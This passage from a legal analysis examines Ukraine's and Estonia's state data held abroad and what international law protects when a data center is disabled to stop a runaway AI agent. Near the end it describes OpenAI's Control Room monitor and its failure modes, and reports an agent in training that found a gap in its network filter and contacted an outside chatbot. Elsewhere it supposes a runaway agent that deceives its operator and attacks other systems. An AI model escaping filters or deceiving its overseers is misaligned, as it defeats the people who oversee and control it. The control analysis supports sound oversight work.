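Microsoft and Google also took part, though much less is public about what they moved. According to dev.ua's *There are Star Wars, and there are cloud wars*, many state services moved to the three companies' foreign servers free of charge. Oleksandr Krakovetsky, a Ukrainian software executive who holds the title of Microsoft regional director, told the outlet that Microsoft's relief program had given Ukrainian organizations cloud resources worth more than $500 million. He thought the three companies had probably contributed more than $1 billion in total. The Los Angeles Times put the cost of Amazon's whole effort for Ukraine,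 including the data transfer, at about $75 million by late 2022.

Foreign governments play a smaller part in these accounts. The devices passed through Poland, and hackers later claimed that servers there held backups of Ukrainian registers.

Maxwell told the newspaper, "You can't take out the cloud with a cruise missile." That has been true for Ukraine so far because the servers are in countries that Russia has not attacked. But Iran's drone strikes on AWS sites in the Gulf in March 2026 showed that a cloud region is as easy to hit as other buildings.

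### What a cloud contract lets the provider do

Ukraine's contracts with the cloud companies are not public, but Resolution 1500 lists what such a contract must cover, including the ministry's access to its data, security, the deadline for reporting cyber incidents, continuity of service, and the return and deletion of data. The Cabinet of Ministers left the details to the parties. The resolution does not require the provider to give notice before suspending the service, and it provides for a force majeure clause in the contract.

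Cloud companies' standard terms tend to favor the provider. They usually let the provider suspend an account immediately if the customer's use threatens its systems or other customers. They also usually excuse failures caused by war or government orders, and limit damages to roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. Governments can often negotiate better terms, but Ukraine had little bargaining power in the spring of 2022.

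Nobody wrote these terms with a runaway AI system in mind, so their effect in an AI emergency must be inferred. Suppose a firm's AI agent and a copy of Ukraine's population register are in the same cloud region. If the agent is attacking other systems, the suspension clause should let the provider suspend the firm's account without affecting the register. The clause would not let the provider suspend the ministry's account, because the ministry has not misused the service.

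The ministry's position gets worse if the provider has to shut down a whole hall or building. If the contract promises continuous service, the ministry would have a claim, but the provider would probably defeat it under the clause about government orders if the host state had ordered the shutdown. If the provider had acted on its own initiative, its defense would be weaker, but the limit on damages would still apply. While hosting was free, a limit based on fees could have reduced the ministry's compensation to almost nothing.

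Compensation would be a poor remedy if a ministry lost its only copy of a register. The ministry needs the provider to warn it, keep the storage systems running as long as possible, and move the register to another site before cutting the power. It can put these duties in its contract with the provider, but only before an emergency.

In the Verkhovna Rada's text of the February 2022 law, Article 10 requires a public body's cloud contract to choose Ukrainian law and Ukrainian courts. If the wartime contracts comply, a ministry could sue at home. It might still have to ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment, and the host state would not be a party to the case.

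### Encryption, local law and the missing treaty

Under Resolution 1500, ministries must encrypt confidential data before sending it abroad over a network and keep it encrypted in backups. Only the ministry, or the register's administrator or technical administrator, may have the keys. The resolution also uses "technical administration" for the services that a foreign cloud company provides, so it could be read as allowing the company to hold keys. By "technical administrator", the drafters presumably meant the Ukrainian bodies that run registers for ministries.

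Encryption is good protection against a host state that wants to read the data, since police who seized a disk would get nothing useful from it without the keys. Encryption does not keep the data available in a power cut, in a fire or after an order to disconnect the servers.

The host state's ordinary law gives Ukraine's data some protection. Its criminal law will normally prohibit hacking and theft, and its police will usually need some legal authority to enter the data center. But any business customer has the same protections, and the host state's parliament can change them. A court order or an emergency law that allowed officials to close the data center would normally also apply to the servers holding Ukraine's data. Ukraine would then have to argue that general international law gives a state's records more protection than a company's, even when the state stores them on a company's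 machines.

The provider's home country is another source of risk. Maksym Kurochko, co-founder of the Ukrainian cloud company GigaCloud, told dev.ua that US law governs Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle wherever they operate. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but he is right about jurisdiction. If the US government gave a cloud company an order like the one it gave Anthropic in June 2026, the order could affect a data center in Europe without the host state's involvement.

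No publicly known treaty gives Ukraine's data in foreign clouds the kind of inviolability that Luxembourg granted Estonia. The Ministry of Digital Transformation's draft strategy for 2026–2031, *Концепція розвитку хмарних послуг в Україні на період 2026–2031 років*, presents data embassies as something Ukraine has yet to build. Ukraine could put a data center inside one of its diplomatic missions, or rent space in a partner country under an international arrangement that gives the premises and equipment a status equivalent to diplomatic inviolability.

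The draft treats a mission's premises as sovereign Ukrainian territory, a mistake officials have also made about Estonia's site. A mission would still be a strong legal choice, because the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects its premises and archives. Any encrypted backups Ukraine has placed in its embassies under the March 2022 law already have that protection, unlike copies in a nearby commercial data center.

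### The attack on the justice ministry's registers

On December 19, 2024, hackers attacked the registers of Ukraine's justice ministry, which manages around 60 state databases. Ukrainian officials blamed Russia. According to The Record's *Ukraine restores state registers after suspected Russian cyberattack*, agencies had to record births, marriages and deaths on paper, and property sales and mortgages stopped. The ministry restored its civil registers on January 4 and announced later that month that the critical registers were working.

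It is unclear whether copies abroad helped. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's biggest cyber attack on Ukraine* (2024) reported that the hackers claimed to have destroyed everything they reached, including backups on servers in Poland. Prime Minister Denys Shmyhal told parliament that every register had backups with data up to December 18, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Premier says restoration of Justice Ministry registers will take one to two*. Former justice minister Denys Malyuska said in dev.ua's *Former Minister of Justice Malyuska on the consequences of the Russian cyberattack* that the attackers had deleted the civil status register but the ministry had many copies.

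Justice Minister Olha Stefanishyna insisted that no data had been lost, according to Ukrinform's *State registers fully restored following cyberattack, Ukrainian data remain intact*. None of these officials said where the surviving backups were. The recovery shows that Ukraine had usable copies somewhere, but it does not confirm or refute the claim about Poland.

If the claim is true, the attackers reached the foreign copies through systems that could write to them. A treaty would have done little to prevent this, because Poland could have promised to keep intruders out of a server room but could hardly have stopped someone with stolen Ukrainian credentials from deleting files remotely. A disconnected copy would have been safer, and Resolution 1500 requires ministries to make encrypted backups on separate physical media.

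In April 2025, Ukraine's cybersecurity coordination center decided that state bodies must keep backups on Ukrainian territory and under Ukrainian jurisdiction, though not only there, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Cyberattack on the Ministry of Justice and «Ukrzaliznytsia», Ukraine’s Digital Sovereignty* (2025). The decision may reflect disappointment with the foreign copies, a general worry about dependence on foreign technology (the meeting's other subject), or both.

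### The dispute over bringing the data home

By the spring of 2025, some organizations' free hosting had ended, and dev.ua reported that the managers who ran the systems did not want to return to Ukrainian data centers. Local cloud companies argued that the foreign providers were locking customers in. Maksym Ageev, head of the data center company De Novo, said one customer faced a charge of up to $200,000 to take a backup out of Microsoft's Azure. Krakovetsky replied that Azure had no hidden fees and that moving between any two platforms takes time and money. By either account, a ministry that wants a second copy elsewhere as insurance against a shutdown would have to spend money to move the data.

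The legal dispute began in December 2024, when Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation published draft rules to carry out the cloud law. The draft would have let public bodies buy from unregistered providers only until March 31, 2025. Microsoft warned that it and other foreign providers would then have to stop serving most of Ukraine's public sector, according to the ministry's consultation report, *Звіт про результати публічного громадського обговорення проекту постанови Кабінету Міністрів України*. AWS largely agreed. The ministry answered that the wartime rules would stay as they were, but it moved the deadline to the end of 2025.

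The cabinet adopted the rules on February 11, 2025. They include a model contract for public bodies that buy cloud services, according to Asters' *New Regulation of Cloud and Data Center Services in Ukraine*. In December 2025, the cabinet extended the transition period again, to December 31, 2026, according to the American Chamber of Commerce in Ukraine's *Cabinet of Ministers Extended Transitional Period for Public Procurement of Cloud Services*.

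Fedorov said that the February 2025 rules would let registers stay abroad after the war, which is hard to reconcile with the two statutes from 2022. The March law requires authorities to bring registers and backups home within six months of the end of martial law, and the cloud law bans foreign hosting for registers created by statute. A cabinet resolution cannot override either law, so Parliament would have to amend them. The chamber of commerce has asked for changes to the cloud law.

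In June 2026, the cabinet approved a bill to amend that law, according to SUD.UA's *The Cabinet of Ministers approved the draft law* (2026), and then registered it in parliament as No. 15344. SUD.UA's *Cloud services and data centers await new operating rules* says the bill's declared aims include clearer terminology and a clearer definition of who takes part in the cloud market. Those aims alone would not lift the ban on foreign hosting.

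Under the draft strategy for 2026–2031, Ukraine would keep its most sensitive data in a national cloud, in underground or reinforced data centers at home, and hold backups in data embassies abroad. It would still use commercial clouds, but the most important foreign copies would have a legal status much closer to that of the data in Estonia's data embassy.

### How Ukraine's position differs from Estonia's

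| | Estonia in Luxembourg | Ukraine in foreign commercial clouds |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | A trial in 2014, a treaty in 2017 and hosting from 2018 | A handwritten list on the day of the invasion, with storage devices in Ukraine about three days later |
| Main protection | A treaty that makes the room and the archives inviolable | Service contracts, encryption and the host state's ordinary law |
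| Who owes the guest state a working service | Luxembourg | The provider |
| Space | A reserved room in a state-owned data center | Normally shared machines; Ukraine's rules do not require separate ones |
| Location | Public | Mostly secret |
| Use | Copies of registers, with live services in preparation | Backups and live services |
| Time limit | None, but either country can withdraw with 24 months' notice | Martial law plus six months, under Ukraine's own law |
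| Route for a complaint about lost service | Negotiation with Luxembourg, then arbitration | A claim against the provider under the contract |

Who owes the service would matter most on the first day of a shutdown. Luxembourg's government would know about Estonia's room and would have to consider its treaty obligations before cutting power to the building. A government closing a commercial data center might learn that the center held Ukraine's register only when the provider objected, and it would have no specific promise to Ukraine to weigh against the danger.

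Ukraine's ministries will also have six months after martial law ends to move their registers home, quite possibly while the country's power grid and data centers still need repair. During the move, a register might exist in fewer places than usual, and a shutdown abroad would then do more damage.

Ukraine may be better off than Estonia in one practical respect. Estonia's best legal protection covers a single room, so one power cut could take every system in it offline. A cloud customer can keep copies in several countries and with more than one company, and a ministry that has paid for this could lose a whole building without losing its register. But the ministry has to arrange those copies itself.

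## What general international law protects, and which states it binds

A guest state without a treaty like Estonia's still has some protection, because a few rules of international law apply to almost every state. Governments developed these rules for embassies, state property and borders, long before they rented servers abroad. The judgments and articles that interpret the rules don't cover runaway AI systems, so any application to a shutdown is an inference.

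### Whether a population register belongs to an embassy's archives

Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations makes a diplomatic mission's archives and documents inviolable "at any time and wherever they may be", and the UK's *Diplomatic Privileges Act 1964* reproduces this wording. Eileen Denza's *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* describes participation in the convention as near-universal. The convention's main rules also bind the few states outside it as customary international law (rules that states follow in practice because they consider them binding). CCDCOE's *Diplomatic and consular law*, from a legal reference site run by a NATO-accredited cyber defense center in Tallinn, confirms this.

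The phrase "wherever they may be" covers almost any place. An embassy's files stay protected in a rented warehouse, or on a train where a diplomat left them by mistake. Denza's commentary on the convention, which Raab-Gray and Marelli quote, extends this to cyberspace and to computer storage outside the host state, because Article 24 could not otherwise keep modern records confidential. An embassy does not lose the protection just by moving its correspondence to a cloud company's servers.

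But Article 24 covers only the archives "of the mission", and a population register usually belongs to an interior or justice ministry. The closest authority is the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Bancoult No 3) v Secretary of State* (2018). Bancoult, who chaired a group of refugees from the Chagos Islands, challenged Britain's decision to create a marine reserve there. He relied on a 2009 cable from the US embassy in London to Washington, which WikiLeaks had passed to newspapers. The British government objected that no British court could use the cable as evidence because it was part of the embassy's inviolable archive.

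All seven justices rejected the objection. Lord Mance reasoned that the copy of the cable at the State Department was in the custody of the US federal government and was not part of the London embassy's archive. The leak had probably come from such a copy. Lord Sumption proposed a test of control, which the UK Supreme Court sets out in its summary. Under this test, a document belongs to a mission's archives if the mission's personnel, rather than other agents of the same state, control it, either directly or through the terms on which they passed it on. Its origin and contents are irrelevant.

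A diplomatic cable can lose its protection in a ministry's files, so a register that never passed through an embassy has little claim to protection. Ukraine's registers in commercial clouds almost certainly fall outside Article 24, because ministries and the bodies that run registers for them control the data. However, the entries that a consulate itself makes and keeps are consular archives, because the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations lists passports and civil registration among a consulate's tasks. These entries cover only a small part of a country's population.

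A guest state could try to bring a whole register under Article 24 by giving its embassy real control over a copy. The embassy would sign the contract with the cloud company, and its staff would hold the encryption keys. Lady Hale thought that control should include any restrictions the embassy places on further use of a document, such as a confidentiality marking. The embassy should therefore also set written terms for the ministry's use of the copy.

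This might work for a stored backup. It would be much harder to defend for a live register that civil servants at home update all day, since they would control it. The host state could also object that keeping a population register is not an embassy's work. Each side could cite Lord Sumption's judgment, because he explained Article 24 as a way to keep the mission's work confidential but also held that a document's contents do not matter.

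The emphasis on confidentiality is also a problem for public state registers. Lord Mance and Lord Sumption, discussing evidence in court, both thought that a document loses its inviolability once it is freely available to the public, because there is no secret left to protect. That reasoning would leave exposed any register that anyone may read, such as a country's official gazette and, in many countries, the land register. Yet the guest state needs those copies to survive and stay online, whether or not they are secret. A court might well distinguish between reading a public record and destroying the last copy of it, but the judgment gives little direct support for that.

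Lord Mance also left open a possible exception for "extraordinary circumstances". In the 1940s, Canadian courts let prosecutors use papers that a defector had taken from the Soviet embassy, partly because of a state's right of self-preservation. Lord Mance called that decision controversial and did not need to rule on it. The embassy staff in that case had conspired against the host state, which a guest state does not do merely by keeping a register in the same building as a dangerous AI agent.

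### The duty to protect archives from others

The UK Supreme Court rejected the international lawyer F. A. Mann's argument that inviolability only means freedom from official interference. Lord Sumption relied on the 1980 judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in the Tehran hostages case. The ICJ held that Iran had breached its obligations by failing to prevent or end the occupation of the US embassy by Iranian militants. The breach extended to Article 24, although that article does not expressly require the host state to protect archives from other people.

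If an AI agent attacked an embassy's files in a commercial data center, the host state would therefore have to take reasonable steps to stop it. Cutting the power to the whole building would be one way to do so, but it could damage the same files, so the duty to protect archives is also a reason to choose the method carefully.

### Control over data in a cloud

Records that qualify as archives are still stored and processed on a cloud company's machines. In *Hacking international organizations*, Buchan and Tsagourias (2022) address this problem for bodies such as the United Nations. In their view, an organization controls data if it can, for example, access, modify, delete or transfer it. Raab-Gray and Marelli read this to mean that the organization does not need exclusive control, so the data can stay protected even if the cloud company owns the servers, employs the technicians and holds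 the keys to the building.

Protection ends if the owner gives up control. In the Lieber Institute's *Hacking International Organizations* (2021), Buchan and Tsagourias explain that data stops being part of an organization's archives once the organization has shared it and given up control of it. An ordinary cloud customer has not given up control, because it can still log in, change its files and copy them elsewhere, and its contract will usually require the cloud company to keep them confidential.

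When a provider suspends an account or cuts off a data hall, the customer loses all these abilities at once. It would be strange if that also ended the data's protection, because interfering with the data would then remove the rule against interference. The Tehran judgment supports the customer, since the ICJ found that Iran was still in breach of Article 24 while militants were claiming to hold documents from the embassy's archives. Losing records against one's will therefore does not end their inviolability.

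Raab-Gray and Marelli use the same finding to argue more broadly that control need not be exclusive. That argument is weaker, because the militants had taken the papers by force and nobody at the embassy had agreed to share them. The case is of little help in judging an owner that voluntarily hands its files to a company. The cloud customer's contract and continuing access to the files are better evidence of control.

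The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* is an influential but non-binding study of international law and cyber operations by a group of experts. According to Raab-Gray and Marelli, it discusses diplomatic archives in a private cloud but leaves open how the law treats those in a public one, where many customers use the same service.

Buchan and Tsagourias add that archives and documents must be identifiable as an organization's official records. A similar condition for states would be a problem for Ukraine, which keeps the location of its registers mostly secret. An acting state could say it had no way to recognize a Ukrainian register among thousands of encrypted files. Ukraine could weaken that defense by telling the host government in confidence which data center holds the copy.

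### The Red Cross agreement with Luxembourg

The fullest written statement of how inviolability applies to data is the ICRC's agreement with Luxembourg, which the parties signed on June 1, 2022. It entered into force on September 5, 2023. Its drafters copied several clauses from Estonia's treaty, but they went further in ways that would matter to a guest state in a commercial cloud:

- The ICRC's archives include all data, systems and equipment that it owns, uses or holds, wherever they are. Estonia's treaty covers only what is in its reserved room.
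- The rule against entry applies to the ICRC's part of a data center even if it rents the space from a company.
- Luxembourg may not interfere with the ICRC's premises, property or archives "by cyber means".
- The ICRC's communications are inviolable, including data in transit.
- Luxembourg must warn the ICRC without undue delay if it learns that a cyber operation is harming the ICRC's systems or is about to do so, even indirectly.

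The agreement does not define "cyber means". Raab-Gray and Marelli interpret the phrase as covering anything the state does remotely against the ICRC's data or systems, including disrupting them. On that reading, an official who disconnected the ICRC's servers remotely would breach the agreement just as clearly as one who entered the data center and unplugged them. The duty to warn would also be useful if an AI agent were spreading through a data center where the ICRC had systems. Luxembourg would probably have to tell the ICRC as soon as it knew, which might leave time to copy the data elsewhere.

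As in Estonia's treaty, Luxembourg may presume consent to enter the data center in a fire or another emergency. Raab-Gray and Marelli explain that a fire could destroy the data of many people and organizations, and the ICRC's staff may not be there to deal with it. This reasoning fits an emergency inside the building better than harm happening elsewhere while the building is intact. It is also only the view of two ICRC employees, so it would not settle how to read the similar clause in Estonia's treaty. The ICRC's ordinary offices in Luxembourg have no emergency exception of this kind.

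Commercial sites also get less active protection. Luxembourg must guard the ICRC's space to the same standard as its own data centers, but only where Luxembourg provides the space. Raab-Gray and Marelli point out that the authorities may be unable to do as much in a building run by a company. An AI firm is more likely to be a tenant in a company-run building.

The agreement does not settle whether rented server space can count as an organization's premises. Raab-Gray and Marelli base their argument for dedicated servers on how lawyers already treat premises. These include parts of buildings, whoever owns them, as long as the organization uses them for its work, and it may use any number of buildings. Buchan and Tsagourias are stricter in the Lieber Institute post, excluding computer systems on servers outside the organization's own physical premises.

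A guest state's dedicated servers may stand in the same hall as an AI agent's machines. If the guest state's racks count as premises, officials need consent to enter that part of the hall, even if they intend to touch only the agent's machines. If the racks hold archives but are not premises, officials may walk past them but must leave the data alone. The second rule would make it much easier to shut down the agent without breaching international law.

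The ICRC is not a state, which limits how far a guest state can use its agreement as a model. An international organization has no territory, so it has to keep all its files in other countries. Treaties such as the 1946 convention on the privileges of the United Nations therefore protect the archives of the whole organization. A state can keep its ministries' files at home, protected by its own police, and the diplomatic convention protects only the files of its missions. Raab-Gray and Marelli's conclusion that data on shared machines is still part of the archives is reasonable for the ICRC, but no general rule protects a ministry's data in the same way.

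Alejandro Escobar, Joyce Adetutu and Stuart Blythe of the law firm Baker Botts similarly write in Bloomberg Law that the diplomatic and consular treaties were not designed for data embassies and that relying on them alone would be risky. Lawyers who advise on international agreements stand to gain from recommending a new one, but the Bancoult judgment suggests that these three are right.

### Immunity of state property from courts

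Unlike Article 24, state immunity covers a state's property whether an embassy or a ministry uses it. In *Germany v. Italy* (2012), the ICJ held that Italy had broken international law by allowing a legal charge on Villa Vigoni, a German-owned cultural center in Italy. Germany was using the building for a non-commercial government purpose and had not consented to the charge. A server that holds a population register also serves a non-commercial government purpose.

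Under a 2004 United Nations convention on state immunity, which few states have ratified, courts may not treat a state's archives as commercial property and seize them to satisfy a judgment, unless the state has put them up for sale. This protection is not limited to the archives of missions.

The protection is still a poor fit for an AI shutdown. It mainly stops courts from seizing or freezing a state's property to satisfy someone's claim. An order for a data center to disconnect a dangerous AI agent would not serve that purpose, and it would probably be addressed to the provider or the AI firm. The 2004 convention also treats a case as one against a foreign state if it "in effect seeks to affect" that state's property, rights or interests. A guest state could argue that a shutdown case does this, but the court would probably answer that the order seeks to stop the agent and that any effect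 on the register is incidental.

Ownership also matters. A guest state that owns the servers in a reserved room can identify them as its property. In a shared cloud, the provider owns all the machines, so the guest state would have to claim the data itself as property. Raab-Gray and Marelli acknowledge that lawyers have not settled whether anyone can own data. They propose control as an alternative to ownership for international organizations, and a guest state could ask a court to apply the same idea to state property.

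### The sovereignty of the host state and the guest state

Sovereignty gives the host state authority over the data centers on its territory, including those that hold foreign records. Austria's position paper, reproduced in CCDCOE's *National position of Austria (2024)*, takes this view and, unusually, also discusses data embassies. Sovereignty is therefore an argument in favor of a shutdown ordered by the host state, but it is the main legal obstacle to one ordered by an outside state without the host's consent.

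Acting over a network probably does not avoid that obstacle. According to the newsletter Ambassador at Large, Britain's highest court ruled by three votes to two that remotely hacking a computer in Britain is an act in Britain and directly interferes with the country's territorial sovereignty. Activists had accused Bahrain of putting spyware on their computers, and Bahrain had argued that its agents would have been abroad. The ruling concerned a personal-injury exception to state immunity, so it gives a guest state no claim over a lost register. But it suggests that an outside state sending a shutdown command from its own capital is acting on the host state's territory.

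The guest state's sovereignty is harder to rely on. Austria considers that a state can violate another's sovereignty by interfering with its inherently governmental functions, and that even a temporary loss of access to essential government services may be enough. Keeping a population register is a governmental function by almost any definition. Austria adds that destroying government data in a data embassy through cyber activity "may be considered" a violation of both the host state's and the guest state's sovereignty.

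Austria's statement helps Estonia, but it is cautious. It mentions destruction but not a server that is merely offline, although Austria's remarks on essential services could cover a live system. It concerns data embassies, and a commercial cloud is not obviously one. Austria also uses "cyber activity" to mean what states do with information technology, so other rules would govern a missile or a severed cable.

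The guest state's argument is even weaker against the host state, because the guest state chose to put a governmental function on foreign territory, under foreign law. If the two states have no treaty protecting the data, the host could reply that it never gave up its authority over the building and that a general safety order does not target any government. The guest state would have a stronger case if the host had known about the register and could easily have spared it.

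Governments also disagree about whether sovereignty is a separate rule in this field. Britain has argued since 2018 that international law does not specifically prohibit violating sovereignty by cyber means, beyond rules such as the ban on intervention. The Czech Republic accepts the rule in its *Position paper on the application of international law in cyberspace* but judges each operation on its facts, because it thinks customary law still needs more state practice. Just Security describes Austria's stance on many of these issues as progressive and says consensus is only beginning to form. A guest state can cite Austria's position, but it could not count on a tribunal to agree.

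The ban on intervention, which Britain does accept, would rarely help the guest state in an AI shutdown. The ban applies only to coercion, meaning an attempt to force another state to change its conduct in matters which that state may decide for itself. An acting state that cuts off an AI agent is not trying to make the guest state do anything.

Sovereignty also comes with a duty to prevent harm to others. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the ICJ held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Austria applies this to computer networks, holding that a state that knows, or should know, of such an activity must take reasonable measures to end it and, at a minimum, inform the victim. Austria's example is a group of criminal hackers, but an AI agent that breaks into foreign hospitals from a commercial data center would be a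 similar problem, and the host state might owe other countries some action against it. Since the duty calls only for reasonable measures, it would not automatically justify closing the whole data center when disconnecting a few racks would work.

### Outside states and other states' missions

Neither Estonia's treaty nor the ICRC's agreement binds states that are not party to it, under the rule in Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Austria's paper makes the same point about data embassies in general.

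The diplomatic convention is different because nearly every state has joined it. The question is whether it requires a state to respect foreign missions everywhere or only those on its own territory. Suppose Ukraine's embassy in the host state keeps a properly controlled archive in a commercial data center, and an outside state disables the site. The outside state is a party to the convention but does not host the embassy.

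The convention's text supports both answers. Article 22 forbids agents of the "receiving State", the convention's term for the host, to enter an embassy without consent. Article 40 expressly requires third states to protect official correspondence in transit through their territory. One can infer that the drafters knew how to bind third states and chose to do so only in a few situations. But Article 24 makes archives inviolable "wherever they may be" without specifying who must respect this, and a mission's files could easily be in a third country.

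The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* experts were divided over whether all states, or only the host state, must respect archives stored on private servers, according to a note on the CCDCOE page. They agreed more readily about data in transit, which third states may not intercept, as Raab-Gray and Marelli report. An embassy's file could therefore have clearer protection from outside states while it is crossing a network than once it is stored on a private server.

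Lord Sumption's judgment offers some support for the broader view. He wrote that Article 24 describes the status of a mission's archives "erga omnes", meaning toward everyone. But in the next sentence he described giving effect to that status as the receiving state's duty, and the case concerned only what British courts could do. His remark can hardly be read as a ruling on outside states.

In their Lieber Institute post, Buchan and Tsagourias argue that states owe broad duties to international organizations. They note that 162 states have ratified the 1946 UN convention and that later treaties repeat its main provisions, often word for word. They conclude that these protections have become customary law and bind even states that never joined a particular organization. State practice on data embassies is too limited to support a separate customary rule. The first treaty dates from 2017, and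 only a handful of governments have made such arrangements.

Their 2022 article also considers an indirect form of protection. Hacking an organization's data can violate the sovereignty of the state where the servers are, even if the organization's own privileges do not bind the hacker. A guest state could benefit in the same way. But the claim would belong to the host state, which might not pursue it if it had quietly welcomed the shutdown.

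Two attacks on diplomatic buildings show how states behave in practice. On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. China called this a violation of its sovereignty and of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations. The United States said it had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency and had used faulty maps. It apologized, made what it described as a voluntary payment of $4.5 million to the victims and their families, and later agreed to pay $28 million for the damage to the embassy.

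On April 1, 2024, an airstrike destroyed a building of Iran's consulate next to its embassy in Damascus and killed several Revolutionary Guard officers. Iran and Syria blamed Israel, which did not officially claim the strike. An Israeli military spokesman said the building was a military site, not a consulate or embassy. The European Union condemned the strike and called for diplomatic premises to be respected in all circumstances. In the UN Security Council, the United States, Britain and France opposed a statement condemning the strike. Diplomats said the three had told colleagues that many facts were still unclear.

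The United States blamed a mistake, and the Israeli spokesman disputed what the building was. Neither accused state publicly argued that an outside state may bomb an embassy because the diplomatic convention binds only the host. This is modest evidence that states think they must respect missions in other countries too, but it is not conclusive, since a government may have political reasons to avoid a legal argument that would endanger its own embassies. Both attacks also hit occupied buildings on another state's territory, which raises the separate question of whether the use of force was lawful. They are very weak evidence of how states see their duties toward a ministry's data in a rented server hall.

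Rachovitsa's 2026 paper on data embassies addresses outside states more directly. According to its abstract on Legal Theory Blog, the paper challenges the assumption that a state can exercise sovereignty effectively only within its own territory. If a state can exercise sovereignty through a server room abroad, an attack on the room injures the guest state as well as the host. Estonia would then have its own claim against an attacker that had never signed the 2017 treaty. Austria's statement on data embassies leads to the same result, at least where the attacker destroys data by cyber means.

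For a ministry's register in a commercial cloud, with no treaty and no embassy in control of the copy, the general rules come out roughly as follows:

| Rule | Host state as acting state | Outside state as acting state |
|---|---|---|
| Inviolability of a mission's archives | Does not apply, because the ministry controls the data | Does not apply, for the same reason |
| Immunity of state property | Limits seizure by courts, but hardly affects a shutdown order | Same |
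| Guest state's sovereignty | A weak argument, because the host has authority over the site | A better argument, especially if the data is destroyed |
| Host state's sovereignty | Supports the host's right to act | A strong objection, unless the host consents |

If the embassy controls the copy, Article 24 requires the host state to respect it. Whether an outside state must also respect it is disputed.

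### Why a private provider is not bound

The duties of inviolability bind states. A cloud company is not a party to the diplomatic convention or to a data embassy treaty, so it cannot breach either. If it cuts off a ministry's servers on its own initiative, the ministry has a claim under its contract or local law. Austria's paper says companies must respect human rights, but acknowledges that the UN and OECD guidelines on how to do so are not legally binding.

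Under the rules of state responsibility that Austria summarizes, the company's conduct can still count as an act of a state if the company exercises governmental authority or acts on a state's instructions or under its direction or effective control. If the host state's minister tells a provider to cut the power to an embassy's archive, the host state cannot avoid responsibility by arguing that a private technician did it. If the provider acts alone, the host state may still be responsible for failing to protect the archive, as Iran was for failing to protect the US embassy before it endorsed the militants' actions.

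Domestic law can also bind private parties to these rules. In a 1980s case about the International Tin Council, Britain's House of Lords held that private litigants could not use the council's documents as evidence if they knew that someone had passed them on without authority. The litigants had not signed any treaty, but they were bound by British legislation that gave the council's archives the same protection as an embassy's. A host state could similarly pass a law that forbids providers to disconnect a guest state's data without notice. Without such a law, a provider's managers would have no reason to treat an embassy's archive differently from any other customer's files.

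Under the ICRC's agreement with Luxembourg, the provider's staff cannot be required to disclose information they obtained while working for the ICRC, even though they are not parties to the agreement. Luxembourg must also exclude the ICRC's data from any agreement that lets other countries demand data directly from companies for criminal investigations. Raab-Gray and Marelli explain that the officials who make such demands may not know about an organization's immunities, and that some laws let them forbid the company from telling its customer.

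A secret shutdown order could cause the same problem for a guest state. If the order barred the provider from warning the ministry, the guest state would first learn of the shutdown when its servers stopped responding.

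## What each way of disabling a data center does to a foreign state's data

Disabling a data center could harm a guest state in three ways. Other people could read its data, it could be unable to use the data for a time, or it could lose the data for good. Security engineers call the first a loss of confidentiality and the second a loss of availability. When a ministry's servers abroad stop responding, the ministry cannot tell at first whether officials have disconnected them for an hour, someone is copying the disks, or the disks have burned. A harsher method of stopping an AI system does not always cause more of each harm, since a missile can destroy a population register without letting anyone read it.

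### Seven methods compared

No known source examines how each method affects a foreign state's data, so the entries in this table are inferences from how data centers work and from the rules on treaties, archives and contracts. They assume the acting state is targeting the AI tenant and harms the register only as a side effect. "Offline" means the guest state temporarily cannot use the data.

| Method | Reserved room | Dedicated servers | Shared cloud | Protection it mainly touches |
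|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping one AI job or account | No effect | No effect | No effect, unless the agent has taken over the guest state's account | Usually none |
| Switching off the AI tenant's machines | No effect | No effect if the provider picks the right machines | Perhaps a short interruption | The service contract |
| Cutting the building's network lines | Offline | Offline | Offline, unless a copy runs elsewhere | The treaty's rule on communications, or the contract |
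| Cutting power to the building | Offline; the latest entries may be lost | Same | Same, unless a copy runs elsewhere | The duty to provide a working room, or the contract |
| Remote cyber operation | Little effect if the room has separate systems | May be offline, lost or open to reading | Same, with more shared software at risk | The host state's sovereignty, if an outside state acts; any inviolability of archives |
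| Seizing the AI tenant's hardware | No effect | Offline if officials take shared storage; readable if unencrypted | Same, for whatever part of the data is on those disks | Any inviolability of archives; state immunity, if a court orders it |
| Physical destruction of the building | Lost, unless a copy exists elsewhere | Same | Same | The duty to protect the room; any inviolability of archives; the host state's sovereignty, if an outside state acts |

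How the data is hosted matters a great deal when the acting state can pick out particular accounts or machines, but much less in practice when it acts on the whole building.

### Stopping one job or one account

The mildest method is to stop the AI system's work and leave the hardware running. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it could do this for its own research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

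The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes how Control Room stops a training job. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training and can raise an alarm or pause the job. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. When the job next requests output, the inference engine (the software that runs the trained model) checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of permissions, and OpenAI wants to shorten the delay until the stop is immediate. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the engine refuses every request until the service is back.

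This requires the company that runs the model to give each job an identity, send every request through the permission check and accept that a fault in the control system will stop all its work. A colocation landlord can do none of this because it has no access to the software. A cloud company that rents out machines can suspend a customer's account, but it may not be able to see which of the customer's jobs is dangerous. In the RAND scenario of a runaway agent on leased capacity, the agent is deceiving the firm that adapted the model and runs the software. Control Room covers OpenAI's frontier research jobs. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI has separate means of taking its customer-facing services offline.

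The 35 seconds also start only when a person or monitoring system triggers the stop. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

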